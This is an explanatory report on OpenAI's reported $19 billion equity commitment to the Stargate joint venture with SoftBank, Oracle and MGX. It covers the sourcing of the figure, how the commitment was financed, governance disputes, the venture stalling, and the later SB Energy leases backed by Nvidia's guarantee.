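# OpenAI's reported $19 billion commitment to the Stargate joint venture

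## What was OpenAI reported to have committed?

On 22 January 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank would each commit $19 billion to Stargate, a new company for building artificial intelligence (AI) data centers in the United States. According to the reporters, Natasha Mascarenhas and Amir Efrati, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave some colleagues these figures that day and told them that OpenAI would "effectively" hold 40 percent of the venture, which would work as a kind of extension of OpenAI.

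The 40 percent figure for SoftBank has a weaker basis. Mascarenhas and Efrati inferred it from Altman's comments, presumably because the two sums were equal, and did not attribute it to him directly. Reuters asked both companies about the story and neither replied immediately, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19bn to Stargate AI data center*.

Other outlets repeated the story within hours but dropped some of its qualifications. *SoftBank, OpenAI commit $19 billion each to Stargate initiative* (2025), which Investing.com published the same evening, reported that both companies had already "pledged" the money. The Reuters summary omitted the word "effectively" and reported that OpenAI "will hold" 40 percent. The omission may matter because "effectively" could mean that Altman was rounding, or that OpenAI would hold its interest through an indirect arrangement.

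### The White House announcement

US President Donald Trump presented Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025 with Altman, SoftBank's chief executive Masayoshi Son and Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software and cloud company Oracle. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement published by OpenAI and SoftBank the same day, described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The statement named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, a state-owned investment firm from Abu Dhabi, as the initial equity funders, but gave no sum or ownership share for any of them.

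A joint venture is a company that two or more independent firms own together for a particular purpose. The two main ways it can raise money are equity and debt. Equity is money that owners put in for a share of the company and its profits, and it is the first money lost if the business fails. Debt must be repaid with interest however the business does, but it gives the lender no share of ownership. An equity commitment is a promise to put equity in, and the company may call for the money in instalments over several years, or never. The Information therefore reported that OpenAI had promised $19 billion, not that it had paid it.

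OpenAI's $19 billion could buy 40 percent of a company with $100 billion to spend because debt adds to what the venture can build without diluting anyone's equity. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that outside lenders would supply part of the first $100 billion.

The venture was to build compute, the computing capacity, mainly AI chips in data centers, that companies use to train and run AI models. The industry usually measures large data centers by the power they draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is enough for about 700,000 households, according to SiliconANGLE's *New details emerge about Project Stargate as Meta discloses $60B+ AI investment* (2025). Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, puts the total cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at roughly $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Kent Draper of the data center operator IREN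 gave a lower price in The Verge's *Sam Altman’s Stargate is science fiction*, about $3.5 billion for 100 megawatts including chips, or $35 billion per gigawatt. At these prices, $19 billion would pay for between a third and a little over half of a gigawatt. The first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, needs up to 1.2 gigawatts, so OpenAI's reported commitment alone would have covered less than half of it.

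Analysts at S&P Global wrote on 30 January 2025 that the $100 billion was said to include projects already under way, among them Abilene (*SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure*, 2025). The developer Crusoe had started building there in June 2024, seven months before the White House event. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, judged that only the first phase was certain, and that it made up only part of the $100 billion. "Immediately" therefore referred at least partly to construction that would have gone ahead without the new company.

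### Several things with one name

The name Stargate predates the joint venture. In March 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, were planning a data center project that could cost up to $100 billion and would include a supercomputer named Stargate, with a launch in 2028. Reuters relayed the story in *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024). The Information's sourcing resembled that of the $19 billion report. One of the people behind the cost estimate had spoken with Altman about the project, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer*.

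The plan did not go ahead in that form. The Information reported in a separate article on the deal that by January 2025 Altman was not getting enough server capacity from Microsoft to stay ahead of rival developers. The new venture offered another source. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive provider of data infrastructure since 2019. It gave this up when the partners announced Stargate, but kept a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to supply any new capacity OpenAI wanted. The $100 billion figure appears in both plans, but the first was a supercomputer project with Microsoft and the second was a separate company with other funders.

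In September 2025, OpenAI executives used the name Stargate even more broadly, for almost everything the company did on chips and data centers, including projects it had launched months before the White House event, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2025). In a joint release that month, SoftBank (2025), OpenAI and Oracle called Stargate OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform". They also referred to a "10-gigawatt commitment" from January, although the January statement contains no figure in gigawatts.

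"Stargate" can refer to Stargate LLC, the January 2025 joint venture; to the Stargate programme, which covers OpenAI's data center projects in general, whoever owns or finances them; or to individual sites such as Abilene. The reported $19 billion was an equity commitment to Stargate LLC. OpenAI, its suppliers and its landlords have since spent large sums on the programme, but that spending is not evidence that OpenAI paid any of the $19 billion.

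### Do the sum and the stake fit together?

No partner has published a list of contributions, but they can be estimated from the two figures Altman reportedly gave, $19 billion for a 40 percent stake. If every partner pays the same price per percentage point, total equity comes to $47.5 billion (19 ÷ 0.40). OpenAI and SoftBank would supply $38 billion of that for a combined 80 percent, leaving $9.5 billion for the 20 percent that Oracle and MGX would hold. Neither the partners nor The Information published these totals.

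Press reports on the two smaller partners, Oracle and MGX, allow a rough check, but they disagree. Data Center Dynamics, citing The Information, put their combined commitment at $7 billion, which fits The Verge's total of $45 billion for all four partners. TechSpot, relaying a Financial Times report of May 2025, gave $7 billion each. In January, the Financial Times had also reported a lower sum for the two lead partners, given as about $15 billion each in SiliconANGLE's account and more than $15 billion in The Decoder's *OpenAI emerges as sole customer for proposed Stargate AI infrastructure project*. The table shows OpenAI's share under each combination.

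| OpenAI and SoftBank, each | Oracle and MGX, together | Total equity | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19 billion | $9.5 billion (implied by a 40 percent stake) | $47.5 billion | 40 percent |
| $19 billion | $7 billion | $45 billion | 42 percent |
| $19 billion | $14 billion | $52 billion | 37 percent |
| $15 billion | $7 billion | $37 billion | 41 percent |
| $15 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion | 34 percent |

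If each lead partner committed $19 billion, its share would be a few percentage points above or below 40 percent, which is close enough for a chief executive speaking informally. The Financial Times' lower figure, combined with the smaller total for Oracle and MGX, gives the share closest to 40 percent, but the figures are so round that this may well be a coincidence.

The correct reading of the $7 billion is less certain. Gizmodo's *Report Claims Trump’s $500 Billion AI Project ‘Stargate’ Is Designed to Benefit*, which draws on the Financial Times, gives the figure for MGX alone, as does UAE Preferred's *MGX Invests in American AI* (2025), a promotional page. Oracle's $7 billion was for chips at the Abilene site, according to The Decoder's account of the same Financial Times reporting. If Oracle meant to spend that money on its own equipment rather than on shares in Stargate LLC, MGX's $7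 billion would be nearly all of the smaller partners' equity and the total would return to about $45 billion. This would reconcile most of the figures. However, OpenAI and SoftBank named Oracle as an equity funder, so Oracle presumably meant to contribute some equity.

The percentages are also an uncertain guide to ownership, which does not have to follow cash. Partners can agree to count equipment, land or services as contributions, or to divide control and profits differently from the money. The Verge described the exact ownership split as unclear because Altman had called OpenAI and SoftBank general partners, a term from investment funds for the parties that run the fund, as opposed to the limited partners who mainly supply capital. New investors would also change the split, so the reported 40 percent describes at most the opening position. If outsiders bought $20 billion of new equity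 on the same terms, on top of the $45 billion, OpenAI's $19 billion would amount to 29 percent.

### How firm was the commitment?

OpenAI and SoftBank have both confirmed that OpenAI was to be one of four initial equity funders. Their statement gives no further details of OpenAI's contribution, and it describes the plans as intentions. They wrote that they were evaluating more sites "as we finalize definitive agreements", so at least some of the contracts were unsigned on the day of the launch. SoftBank's copy of the statement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), includes a warning that actual results may differ materially from forward-looking statements. The same warning covers everything on SoftBank's website, so it is not evidence of any particular doubt about Stargate.

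The $19 billion figure and the 40 percent stake come from The Information's story, which reported what Altman told colleagues the day after the launch. Altman was in a good position to know the terms, but the figures reached the public second-hand, and his remarks were not a contract. The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei Asia also gave $19 billion each and roughly 40 percent, according to a short item on TipRanks, but it is unclear whether Nikkei had its own sources or was repeating The Information.

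Other reporting supports the general account better than the exact figure. Axios reported that SoftBank and OpenAI were the largest equity investors in the first $100 billion, but gave no amounts. The Financial Times, citing its own sources, reported $15 billion or more in January and 40 percent for each company in May, and some later reports gave $18 billion. It is therefore reasonable to believe that OpenAI had agreed in principle to a sum in the high teens of billions for one of the two largest stakes. It is less clear whether that agreement was binding. One of the Financial Times' sources, quoted by Gizmodo, said of the backers that "they don't have the money committed". Another saw "a real intent to do this" but said the details had not been worked out. These remarks and Altman's can both be accurate, because partners often agree on amounts well before they sign anything that obliges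 them to pay.

Neither OpenAI nor SoftBank has published the agreement among Stargate's owners, a payment schedule or any penalty clause, so "commit" could mean anything from an enforceable debt to a planning figure. The partners registered Stargate LLC in Delaware, where founders of a limited liability company file only a short certificate and can keep the owners' agreement private. That agreement would normally set how much each owner must contribute, when the company can call for the money, and what happens to an owner that does not pay. Delaware law allows penalties as severe as forfeiture of the whole stake, but does not require any.

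A stock market listing might make some of this public, since public companies have to disclose their material obligations. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing, so the draft prospectus was not public at that stage.

Encyclopedia entries still list OpenAI and SoftBank as owners of 40 percent each. They repeat the January 2025 press report, including the half that the reporters had inferred, so they are not independent confirmation that either company paid for or received such a stake. In February 2026 The Information reported that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not actively developing any data centers, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*.

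## How was the $19 billion to be paid for?

OpenAI had far less than $19 billion to spare when Altman reportedly named the figure. It had raised about $20 billion in its whole history, some of it as cloud credits, which can be spent only on a supplier's computing services, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and SoftBank to both invest $19bn in Stargate*. The outlet also understood that OpenAI was losing money, and expected it to sell shares or borrow to pay for its part of the venture.

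OpenAI sold shares, mainly to SoftBank. Most of the equity OpenAI was to put into Stargate LLC would therefore have come from SoftBank, the partner that was supposed to match OpenAI's contribution.

SoftBank seems to have planned its investments in Stargate and OpenAI together. A week after the White House announcement, Weinberg and Osawa's *How SoftBank's Son Made It Back to the White House* reported that Son was planning to put about $40 billion in total into the two. If $19 billion of that was for Stargate, about $21 billion remained for OpenAI, slightly more than the $19 billion OpenAI had reportedly committed to Stargate.

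### The $40 billion round

On 31 March 2025, OpenAI announced that it would raise up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation. SoftBank agreed to provide the full amount but planned to pass $10 billion of it to co-investors, leaving its own share at up to $30 billion, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). The co-investors included Microsoft and the investment firms Coatue, Altimeter and Thrive, according to a source cited in Reuters's *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts*.

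*OpenAI has raised a truly staggering amount of money* (Nusca, 2025), citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI had earmarked about $18 billion of the round for its Stargate commitment. This is close to the $19 billion that Altman reportedly mentioned and matches the $18 billion per partner in some later reports. SoftBank's announcement gives Stargate as one reason for the investment but reserves none of the money for it. Money from a share sale normally goes into a company's general funds, so the earmark may have been only a statement of intent. Nusca also wrongly described the round as a loan, when SoftBank in fact received rights that convert into shares.

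*OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (Ghaffary, 2025) reported that SoftBank would first pay $7.5 billion and its co-investors $2.5 billion, followed by $22.5 billion and $7.5 billion respectively by the end of the year. On that schedule, OpenAI would have had only $10 billion of the new money for most of 2025, so the $40 billion round could not have covered an $18 billion payment to Stargate LLC before December.

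The second payment also depended on OpenAI's corporate restructuring. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, and SoftBank wanted the business to change how it divided profits among its investors. If OpenAI had missed the deadline, the second payment would have shrunk from $30 billion to $10 billion. SoftBank would have owed $20 billion in total, nearly all of which would have gone to the money earmarked for Stargate. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025.

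SoftBank borrowed much of its own contribution. It planned to fund the April payment with loans from Mizuho Bank and other lenders. In *CFO Message* (2025), SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, put the loans at $15 billion, which also covered the $6.5 billion purchase of the chip designer Ampere. The money for OpenAI came from a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term funding. Goto told analysts in SoftBank's *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025) that the company had one year to replace the loan.

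SoftBank also sold assets to fund the December payment. Goto said in SoftBank's *FY25Q2 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025) that it had sold its Nvidia shares largely to fund the OpenAI investment. It had also raised the limit on a loan secured on its shares in the chip designer Arm from $13.5 billion to $20 billion. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank scrambles to find $22.5B for OpenAI* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that on 22 December SoftBank was still choosing between further borrowing against Arm, its stake in T-Mobile and its $27 billion of cash. It paid the $22.5 billion four days later. Co-investors had by then contributed $11 billion, bringing the round to $41 billion, and SoftBank owned about 11 percent of OpenAI, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

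### How equal were the matching stakes?

By a rough calculation, SoftBank was to supply about 88 percent of the two partners' combined commitments. No partner has published these figures, and the calculation assumes that every investor in the round paid for a proportional part of the $18 billion. SoftBank planned to supply $30 billion of the $40 billion round, or 75 percent, so its part of the $18 billion would be $13.5 billion. Adding the $19 billion that SoftBank was to invest directly gives $32.5 billion, out of a combined $37 billion. Using the final size of the round lowers SoftBank's contribution by only about $0.3 billion.

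The proportional assumption is debatable because OpenAI also had revenue and earlier investment, and nobody can say which funds would have gone to Stargate and which to other expenses. Still, the estimate suggests that the "matching" commitments were much weaker evidence of confidence in the venture than $19 billion commitments from two separate investors would have been.

SoftBank's investment in OpenAI bought shares in the whole business rather than a direct share of its Stargate stake. With 40 percent of the venture directly and 11 percent of OpenAI, which held another 40 percent, SoftBank would have had an economic interest of about 44 percent (40 + 0.11 × 40). OpenAI's other owners would have had about 36 percent through their shares, although on the estimate above they supplied only $4.5 billion of the new money.

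The usual defence of this arrangement is that companies often raise equity to pay for investments. An airline that sells shares to buy aircraft owns the aircraft, even if one shareholder bought most of the shares. Other investors joined the same round, so SoftBank was not alone in accepting OpenAI's valuation. This defence seems sound as far as ownership goes.

This argument is less convincing against the broader criticism of circular financing in AI, which is that companies invest in their own customers, who then spend the money with them, so the same dollars count as both investment and demand. SoftBank had several such ties. It had agreed to pay OpenAI $3 billion a year for a business AI service. Arm, about 90 percent owned by SoftBank, hoped to supply chips for Stargate. Arm's finance chief told analysts that a double-digit percentage of Stargate's capacity could mean chips worth tens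 of billions of dollars.

In November 2025, an analyst raised the issue of circular investing among OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle. Goto replied that AI valuations had risen but that SoftBank would invest where it judged them fair, and that strategic importance mattered more to SoftBank than whether a valuation seemed high. This reply addresses the risk of overpaying, but not the risk that investor, customer and supplier would all get into trouble at the same time.

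That second risk has since grown. In February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, which would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13 percent (SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). A month later it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, mainly to fund this investment (SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). The loan is unsecured, falls due in March 2027 and is SoftBank's largest ever dollar loan, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank secures $40B bridge loan to fund its OpenAI bet* (2026). SoftBank drew $10 billion of it for a payment to OpenAI on 1 July (SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026)).

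The Information reported in August that SoftBank had also borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, and might well use such loans to buy more of them. A fall in OpenAI's value would then reduce both the value of SoftBank's largest new investment and the collateral for its debts. None of the 2026 money is known to be for Stargate LLC, but it comes from SoftBank, which was to raise the venture's debt.

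### The debt

Data Center Dynamics calculated that the four partners' reported equity left $55 billion of the first $100 billion still to raise. SoftBank was responsible for raising the debt, according to Axios.

By February 2025 SoftBank was considering project finance, according to *SoftBank weighs debt-heavy financing in US$500b AI push* (2025), a Bloomberg report in The Edge Malaysia. In project finance, a separate company borrows for one site and repays the lenders from that site's income. The lenders have a claim on the site but usually little or none on the parent companies. Pipelines and power plants are often financed this way because long contracts make their income predictable.

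In one scenario, the four partners would contribute about 10 percent of the overall cost as equity and borrow much of the rest. Nikkei had reported a similar share. One possible breakdown was 10 percent common equity, 70 percent senior debt, and 20 percent preferred equity and mezzanine debt. Another had 50 percent senior debt and 40 percent preferred equity and mezzanine debt. The company repays senior debt first. Preferred equity and mezzanine debt rank between senior debt and common equity, and earn a higher return than senior debt for the extra risk.

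The $47.5 billion of total equity implied by Altman's figures is 9.5 percent of $500 billion, very close to this scenario. It is also 47.5 percent of the first $100 billion. The reported $19 billion could therefore have been OpenAI's equity for the entire four-year plan or for its first phase alone. Bloomberg put SoftBank's and OpenAI's contributions to a $500 billion build at between $15 billion and a little less than $25 billion each, which suggests that the $19 billion was for the entire plan.

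A later remark by Goto supports the view that the $19 billion was for the first phase. In February 2026 an analyst asked him about reports that SoftBank would have to provide $18 billion of equity for every $100 billion that Stargate invested. Goto replied that this "previous assumption" had "already been removed", according to SoftBank's *Q3 FY2025 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2026). His wording suggests that $18 billion per $100 billion had once been a working figure. If OpenAI had matched SoftBank at that rate up to $500 billion, each partner would have owed $90 billion, more than twice the size of OpenAI's 2025 funding round.

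SoftBank now decides on equity project by project. Goto said equity would average about 20 percent of the cost and SoftBank and OpenAI would in principle split it equally, although Oracle might lead some projects alone. For $100 billion of jointly funded construction, SoftBank and OpenAI would each contribute about $10 billion, roughly half the earlier figure.

The smaller the equity share, the more any change in a site's value affects its owners. Because the debt stays fixed, the owners receive the whole gain or bear the first losses. The table shows the effect of a 10 percent change in value, ignoring interest and income.

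| Equity as a share of cost | Basis | Value rises 10 percent | Value falls 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5 percent | $47.5 billion for the first $100 billion | owners gain 21 percent | owners lose 21 percent |
| 20 percent | Goto's average in February 2026 | owners gain 50 percent | owners lose 50 percent |
| 10 percent | Bloomberg's scenario of February 2025 | owners double their money | owners lose everything |

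Few if any data centers had carried as much debt as the Bloomberg scenario implied. AI chips may also lose value much faster than pipelines, and the income would depend on a single loss-making tenant. In February 2025, an analyst asked Goto whether OpenAI would guarantee its use of the sites, and whether the lack of a guarantee would change how much equity the projects needed. Goto answered that it was too early to discuss contracts, but that the partners would look carefully at what lenders required (SoftBank, *FY24Q3 Global Conference Call Q&A*, 2025).

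### Did the partners have the money?

Elon Musk, who ran a rival AI company and was then a White House official, disputed the funding as soon as the partners announced it. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote on X, adding that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman denied this, said the first site was already under construction and invited Musk to visit it. Patel and colleagues thought both were partly right, because construction in Texas had begun but SoftBank had nothing close to the sum required.

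The two men were partly arguing about different things. The work at Abilene predated the joint venture, so it was not evidence that SoftBank or OpenAI could pay for the rest. Whether Musk's figure was accurate depends on what "secured" means. An analyst put SoftBank's cash position in February 2025 at ¥5 trillion, or about $33 billion, including unused credit. SoftBank needed part of that to cover two years of bond repayments and had not publicly set any of it aside for Stargate. Goto said on the same call that the $500 billion "is a plan" and might not be fully achieved.

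SoftBank later raised far more than $10 billion. It paid OpenAI $30 billion in 2025, which counts against any claim that it could not find such sums. The evidence on Stargate itself is much more favourable to Musk. In August 2025 an analyst asked about a cash outflow of ¥96.3 billion (around $650 million) in SoftBank's accounts. Goto said the money had gone mainly to Stargate and called it "a relatively small amount" to start the project. SoftBank did not disclose exactly how much of it went to Stargate.

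In September 2025, SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle said they were on a "clear path" to securing the full $500 billion by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Goto told analysts that SoftBank and OpenAI had not yet settled the financing structure for their own 1.5 gigawatts of projects. Those discussions were still at an early stage in February 2026. When an analyst asked on that month's call whether SoftBank had put any cash into Stargate so far, Goto discussed only how future projects would be funded.

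### Who borrowed for the sites?

Other companies borrowed most of the money for OpenAI's data centers. By November 2025 its partners had taken on about $96 billion of debt, according to a Financial Times analysis reported by Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*. The total has three parts:

- SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, had borrowed $30 billion.
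- The investment firm Blue Owl Capital and Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, had taken $28 billion in loans.
- Oracle, the data center developer Vantage and their banks were discussing a further $38 billion.

The last item was still under negotiation, so the partners had so far borrowed about $58 billion, three times OpenAI's reported $19 billion. The tally covers OpenAI's suppliers in general. Its breakdown does not show how much of the $28 billion was for Abilene, and it does not list Stargate LLC as a borrower.

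This arrangement keeps the loans off OpenAI's books, but the lenders still depend on OpenAI paying its bills. OpenAI expected revenue of $20 billion in 2025 and had committed $1.4 trillion to computing power and energy. HSBC analysts estimated that it would need another $207 billion in funding even if its annual revenue passed $200 billion by 2030.

Investors had begun to charge for this risk. The yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years rose by about 0.6 percentage points between late September and late November 2025, to 1.04 percent of the amount insured. For CoreWeave it reached about 6.4 percent. Lenders also assessed each site separately. Talks with a key backer of Oracle's roughly $10 billion Michigan project reportedly stalled in late 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge, and Stargate*. Yet the partners had by then announced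 more than $400 billion of investment under the Stargate name.

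## Who was to control the venture, and what became of it?

In a joint statement in January 2025, OpenAI and SoftBank gave SoftBank "financial responsibility" for Stargate LLC and OpenAI "operational responsibility", and named Masayoshi Son as chairman. Altman reportedly said the venture would work as an extension of OpenAI, which suggests that he expected OpenAI to direct it, although SoftBank was to supply most of the money.

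The division between financial and operational responsibility leaves most practical questions open. Choosing a site, for example, is a financial decision because someone has to buy the land and will own what is built on it, but it also affects operations by determining when power arrives and how many chips can run together. The partners did not publicly say who would decide on sites, design or ownership if they disagreed.

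If votes followed the reported stakes, neither lead partner would have had a majority with its 40 percent. If Oracle and MGX held 10 percent each, a lead partner would have needed the support of both, since one would have brought it only to half. Joint venture agreements usually provide for disagreements in advance, such as by giving the chairman a casting vote, listing decisions that need everyone's consent, or letting one partner buy out the other after a deadlock. None of the partners has published the composition of Stargate LLC's board or its voting rules, so it is unclear whether Son had a casting vote as chairman.

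### How the partnership broke down

In June 2025, five months after the launch, Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that Stargate was not yet formed, according to The Decoder. It is more likely that the owners had not agreed on what each would pay and do than that no company legally existed. The Wall Street Journal reported a month later that there was still no binding agreement on the roles of Oracle and MGX.

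The Journal also found that the venture had not completed a deal for any data center. The partners had announced $100 billion of immediate investment, but they now planned one small data center for 2025, probably in Ohio, as Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank* relayed. This was presumably the site in Lordstown, Ohio, which the companies said in September would open in 2026.

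One dispute was over how many data centers to build on sites tied to SB Energy, a power developer that SoftBank controls. SoftBank stood to gain from using those sites both as an owner of Stargate LLC and as the owner of the developer, whereas OpenAI had no stake in SB Energy at the time. SoftBank also held the Stargate trademark, but OpenAI applied the name to data centers in Abilene and Denton, Texas, in which SoftBank had no part.

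The companies denied that they had stalled, saying in a joint statement that projects were advancing in several states. Altman called the relationship with SoftBank a "wonderful partnership". Projects may well have been advancing in the wider Stargate programme, but most of that programme did not depend on SoftBank.

The largest part of Stargate was an agreement between OpenAI and Oracle, announced in July 2025, to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity in several US locations without SoftBank. OpenAI was to pay more than $30 billion a year, starting within three years, so one year's rent would exceed its whole reported commitment to Stargate LLC. The Decoder reported that the two companies also agreed to share the cost of delays and overruns, as well as any savings.

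In September, the companies valued this partnership at more than $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, about twice the reported rent. The higher figure may include Oracle's own spending on construction and chips, but the companies gave no breakdown.

In the same release, SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle called Stargate OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and did not mention a jointly owned company or MGX. Oracle was to develop three of the five new sites. SoftBank and OpenAI were to develop the other two, in Lordstown and in Milam County, Texas, which together could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, about a fifth of the nearly 7 gigawatts then planned. In practice, Stargate had become a name for a series of separate deals, each with its own owner and terms.

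### Why OpenAI did not build its own data centers

OpenAI had also tried to build its own data centers. After the White House event, its staff looked for sites of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, preferably with power available in 2026 or 2027. Executives discussed making Stargate a separate company that would build data centers and lease them to OpenAI. Some wanted to use it only to raise money, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which draws on The Information's reporting.

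These plans failed over financing, although accounts of the same reporting differ on how. The Decoder wrote that lenders were unwilling to back billion-dollar projects from a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. Tom's Hardware wrote that OpenAI could have borrowed, but only at a significant premium, and that lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease.

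The practical difference may be small. Nvidia estimates that a gigawatt costs at least $50 billion. A builder that borrowed 80 percent of that would owe $40 billion, and each extra percentage point of interest would cost it $400 million a year. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later presented relying on partners as a deliberate way to protect the company's balance sheet. That policy is reasonable, but OpenAI seems to have adopted it only after learning how much the alternative would cost.

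### The February 2026 report

The Information reported on 22 February 2026 that Stargate LLC had no staff and no data centers in development. It cited three people involved in what The Decoder's summary calls a "shelved idea", who described arguments among OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank over responsibilities and structure. The reporter, Anissa Gardizy, wrote the next day that people in the industry, and even inside OpenAI, joked that Stargate was more of a "vibe" than a master plan.

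The company's lack of projects is much stronger evidence than its lack of staff, because the partners had set it up to start spending $100 billion at once. Having no staff would prove little by itself, since some joint ventures only hold assets and employ nobody. The sources were anonymous and all three companies declined to comment, but the sources' account fits Catz's remark, the Journal's reporting and Goto's statement in the same month that talks on financing SoftBank's projects with OpenAI were still at an early stage.

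According to The Information, OpenAI also missed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts through SoftBank and Oracle by the end of 2025, despite the "clear path" the companies had described in September, and turned to other suppliers for more capacity.

The joint venture failed to develop data centers, but construction went ahead elsewhere in the Stargate programme. Oracle began delivering Nvidia equipment to Abilene in June 2025, and by September OpenAI was training and running models there.

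### What replaced the joint venture

SB Energy, whose sites had been a source of conflict, became the main vehicle for OpenAI's work with SoftBank. It started in 2019 as a renewable power developer and moved into data centers only in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026).

The terms came out of a dispute over the Milam County site. OpenAI had hoped the site would be its first self-built data center, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own it outright. OpenAI's team travelled to Japan several times in September and October 2025 for talks with Son that reportedly lasted for hours. The companies announced the site as a joint project on 23 September, at about the time they were arguing over who would own it.

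OpenAI and SoftBank announced a compromise on 9 January 2026. OpenAI signed a lease for a 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County and chose SB Energy to build and operate it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI and SoftBank each agreed to invest $500 million in SB Energy. The three companies also formed a "non-exclusive preferred partnership" that combines OpenAI's designs with SB Energy's construction. SB Energy had recently bought Studio 151, a data center construction and engineering company that had worked with both SB Energy and OpenAI for 18 months (SB Energy, 2026).

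Under this arrangement, SB Energy owns the site and OpenAI controls what goes into it, reportedly including the layout of the computing clusters, the cooling, the racks and the power equipment. OpenAI can therefore decide how many chips work together on one model and how they connect, which affects the speed and cost of training. Tom's Hardware argued that OpenAI had probably wanted this from the start. That may be true of the hardware, but OpenAI had also spent much of 2025 trying to own the buildings.

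OpenAI's $500 million investment was less than 3 percent of the reported $19 billion. The money bought shares in SB Energy rather than going into Stargate LLC, although OpenAI and SB Energy described their partnership as part of Stargate.

SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price. They were part of a package OpenAI received for becoming the anchor tenant in Milam County, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026). SB Energy valued the warrants at $3.6 billion when it issued them in January and at $5.5 billion on 30 June 2026. It treats them as a discount on OpenAI's rent and will deduct their cost from its lease revenue over the leases' terms.

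On paper, OpenAI received warrants worth about seven times the cash it invested. This partly reverses the original plan, under which OpenAI was to pay for its share of a data center company. The valuation is only an estimate because SB Energy's shares do not yet trade. About 1.73 million of the roughly 4 million warrants vest, or become usable, when SB Energy lists on the stock market. Others depend on the company reaching certain market values, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026).

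### The Ohio leases and Nvidia's guarantee

In August 2026, OpenAI signed 17 leases for about 8 gigawatts at PORTS-Pike, a campus that SB Energy plans to build at a former uranium enrichment site in southern Ohio. The 8 gigawatts cover only the computing equipment, and the whole campus will have a power supply of about 10 gigawatts. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised SB Energy, gave the term as 20 years in *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported 10 years in *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026), but the law firm was in a better position to know. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, and OpenAI expects construction to continue through 2032.

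A site this large is a big risk for a landlord with one main tenant. Nvidia has taken on part of that risk by guaranteeing some of the site's residual value, which is what it would still be worth if OpenAI left. If OpenAI abandoned the lease and SB Energy could not find another tenant, SB Energy might have to sell the site for less than the guaranteed value. Nvidia would then pay the difference, up to $105 billion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, which cites the Journal's account.

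The guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia has an option to cover the rest, and if it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026).

The $105 billion is the most Nvidia might owe, and SB Energy cannot spend it on construction. Coverage usually begins when each lease starts, and only certain defaults by the tenant trigger it, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026). The coverage would therefore probably not help SB Energy if the project failed before completion. The maximum comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt, at most half of Nvidia's estimate of the full cost including chips.

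Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that the deal was circular financing, saying that "OpenAI will pay the lease". The guarantee will cost Nvidia little or nothing if OpenAI does pay, but if it does not, Nvidia would lose money as guarantor while one of the largest users of its chips was in trouble.

Nvidia's support also limits OpenAI's control. Under the Milam County compromise, OpenAI had "full say over all hardware decisions", according to Tom's Hardware. In Ohio, Nvidia will be the exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment, so OpenAI cannot install its own AI chips or those of Nvidia's competitors there.

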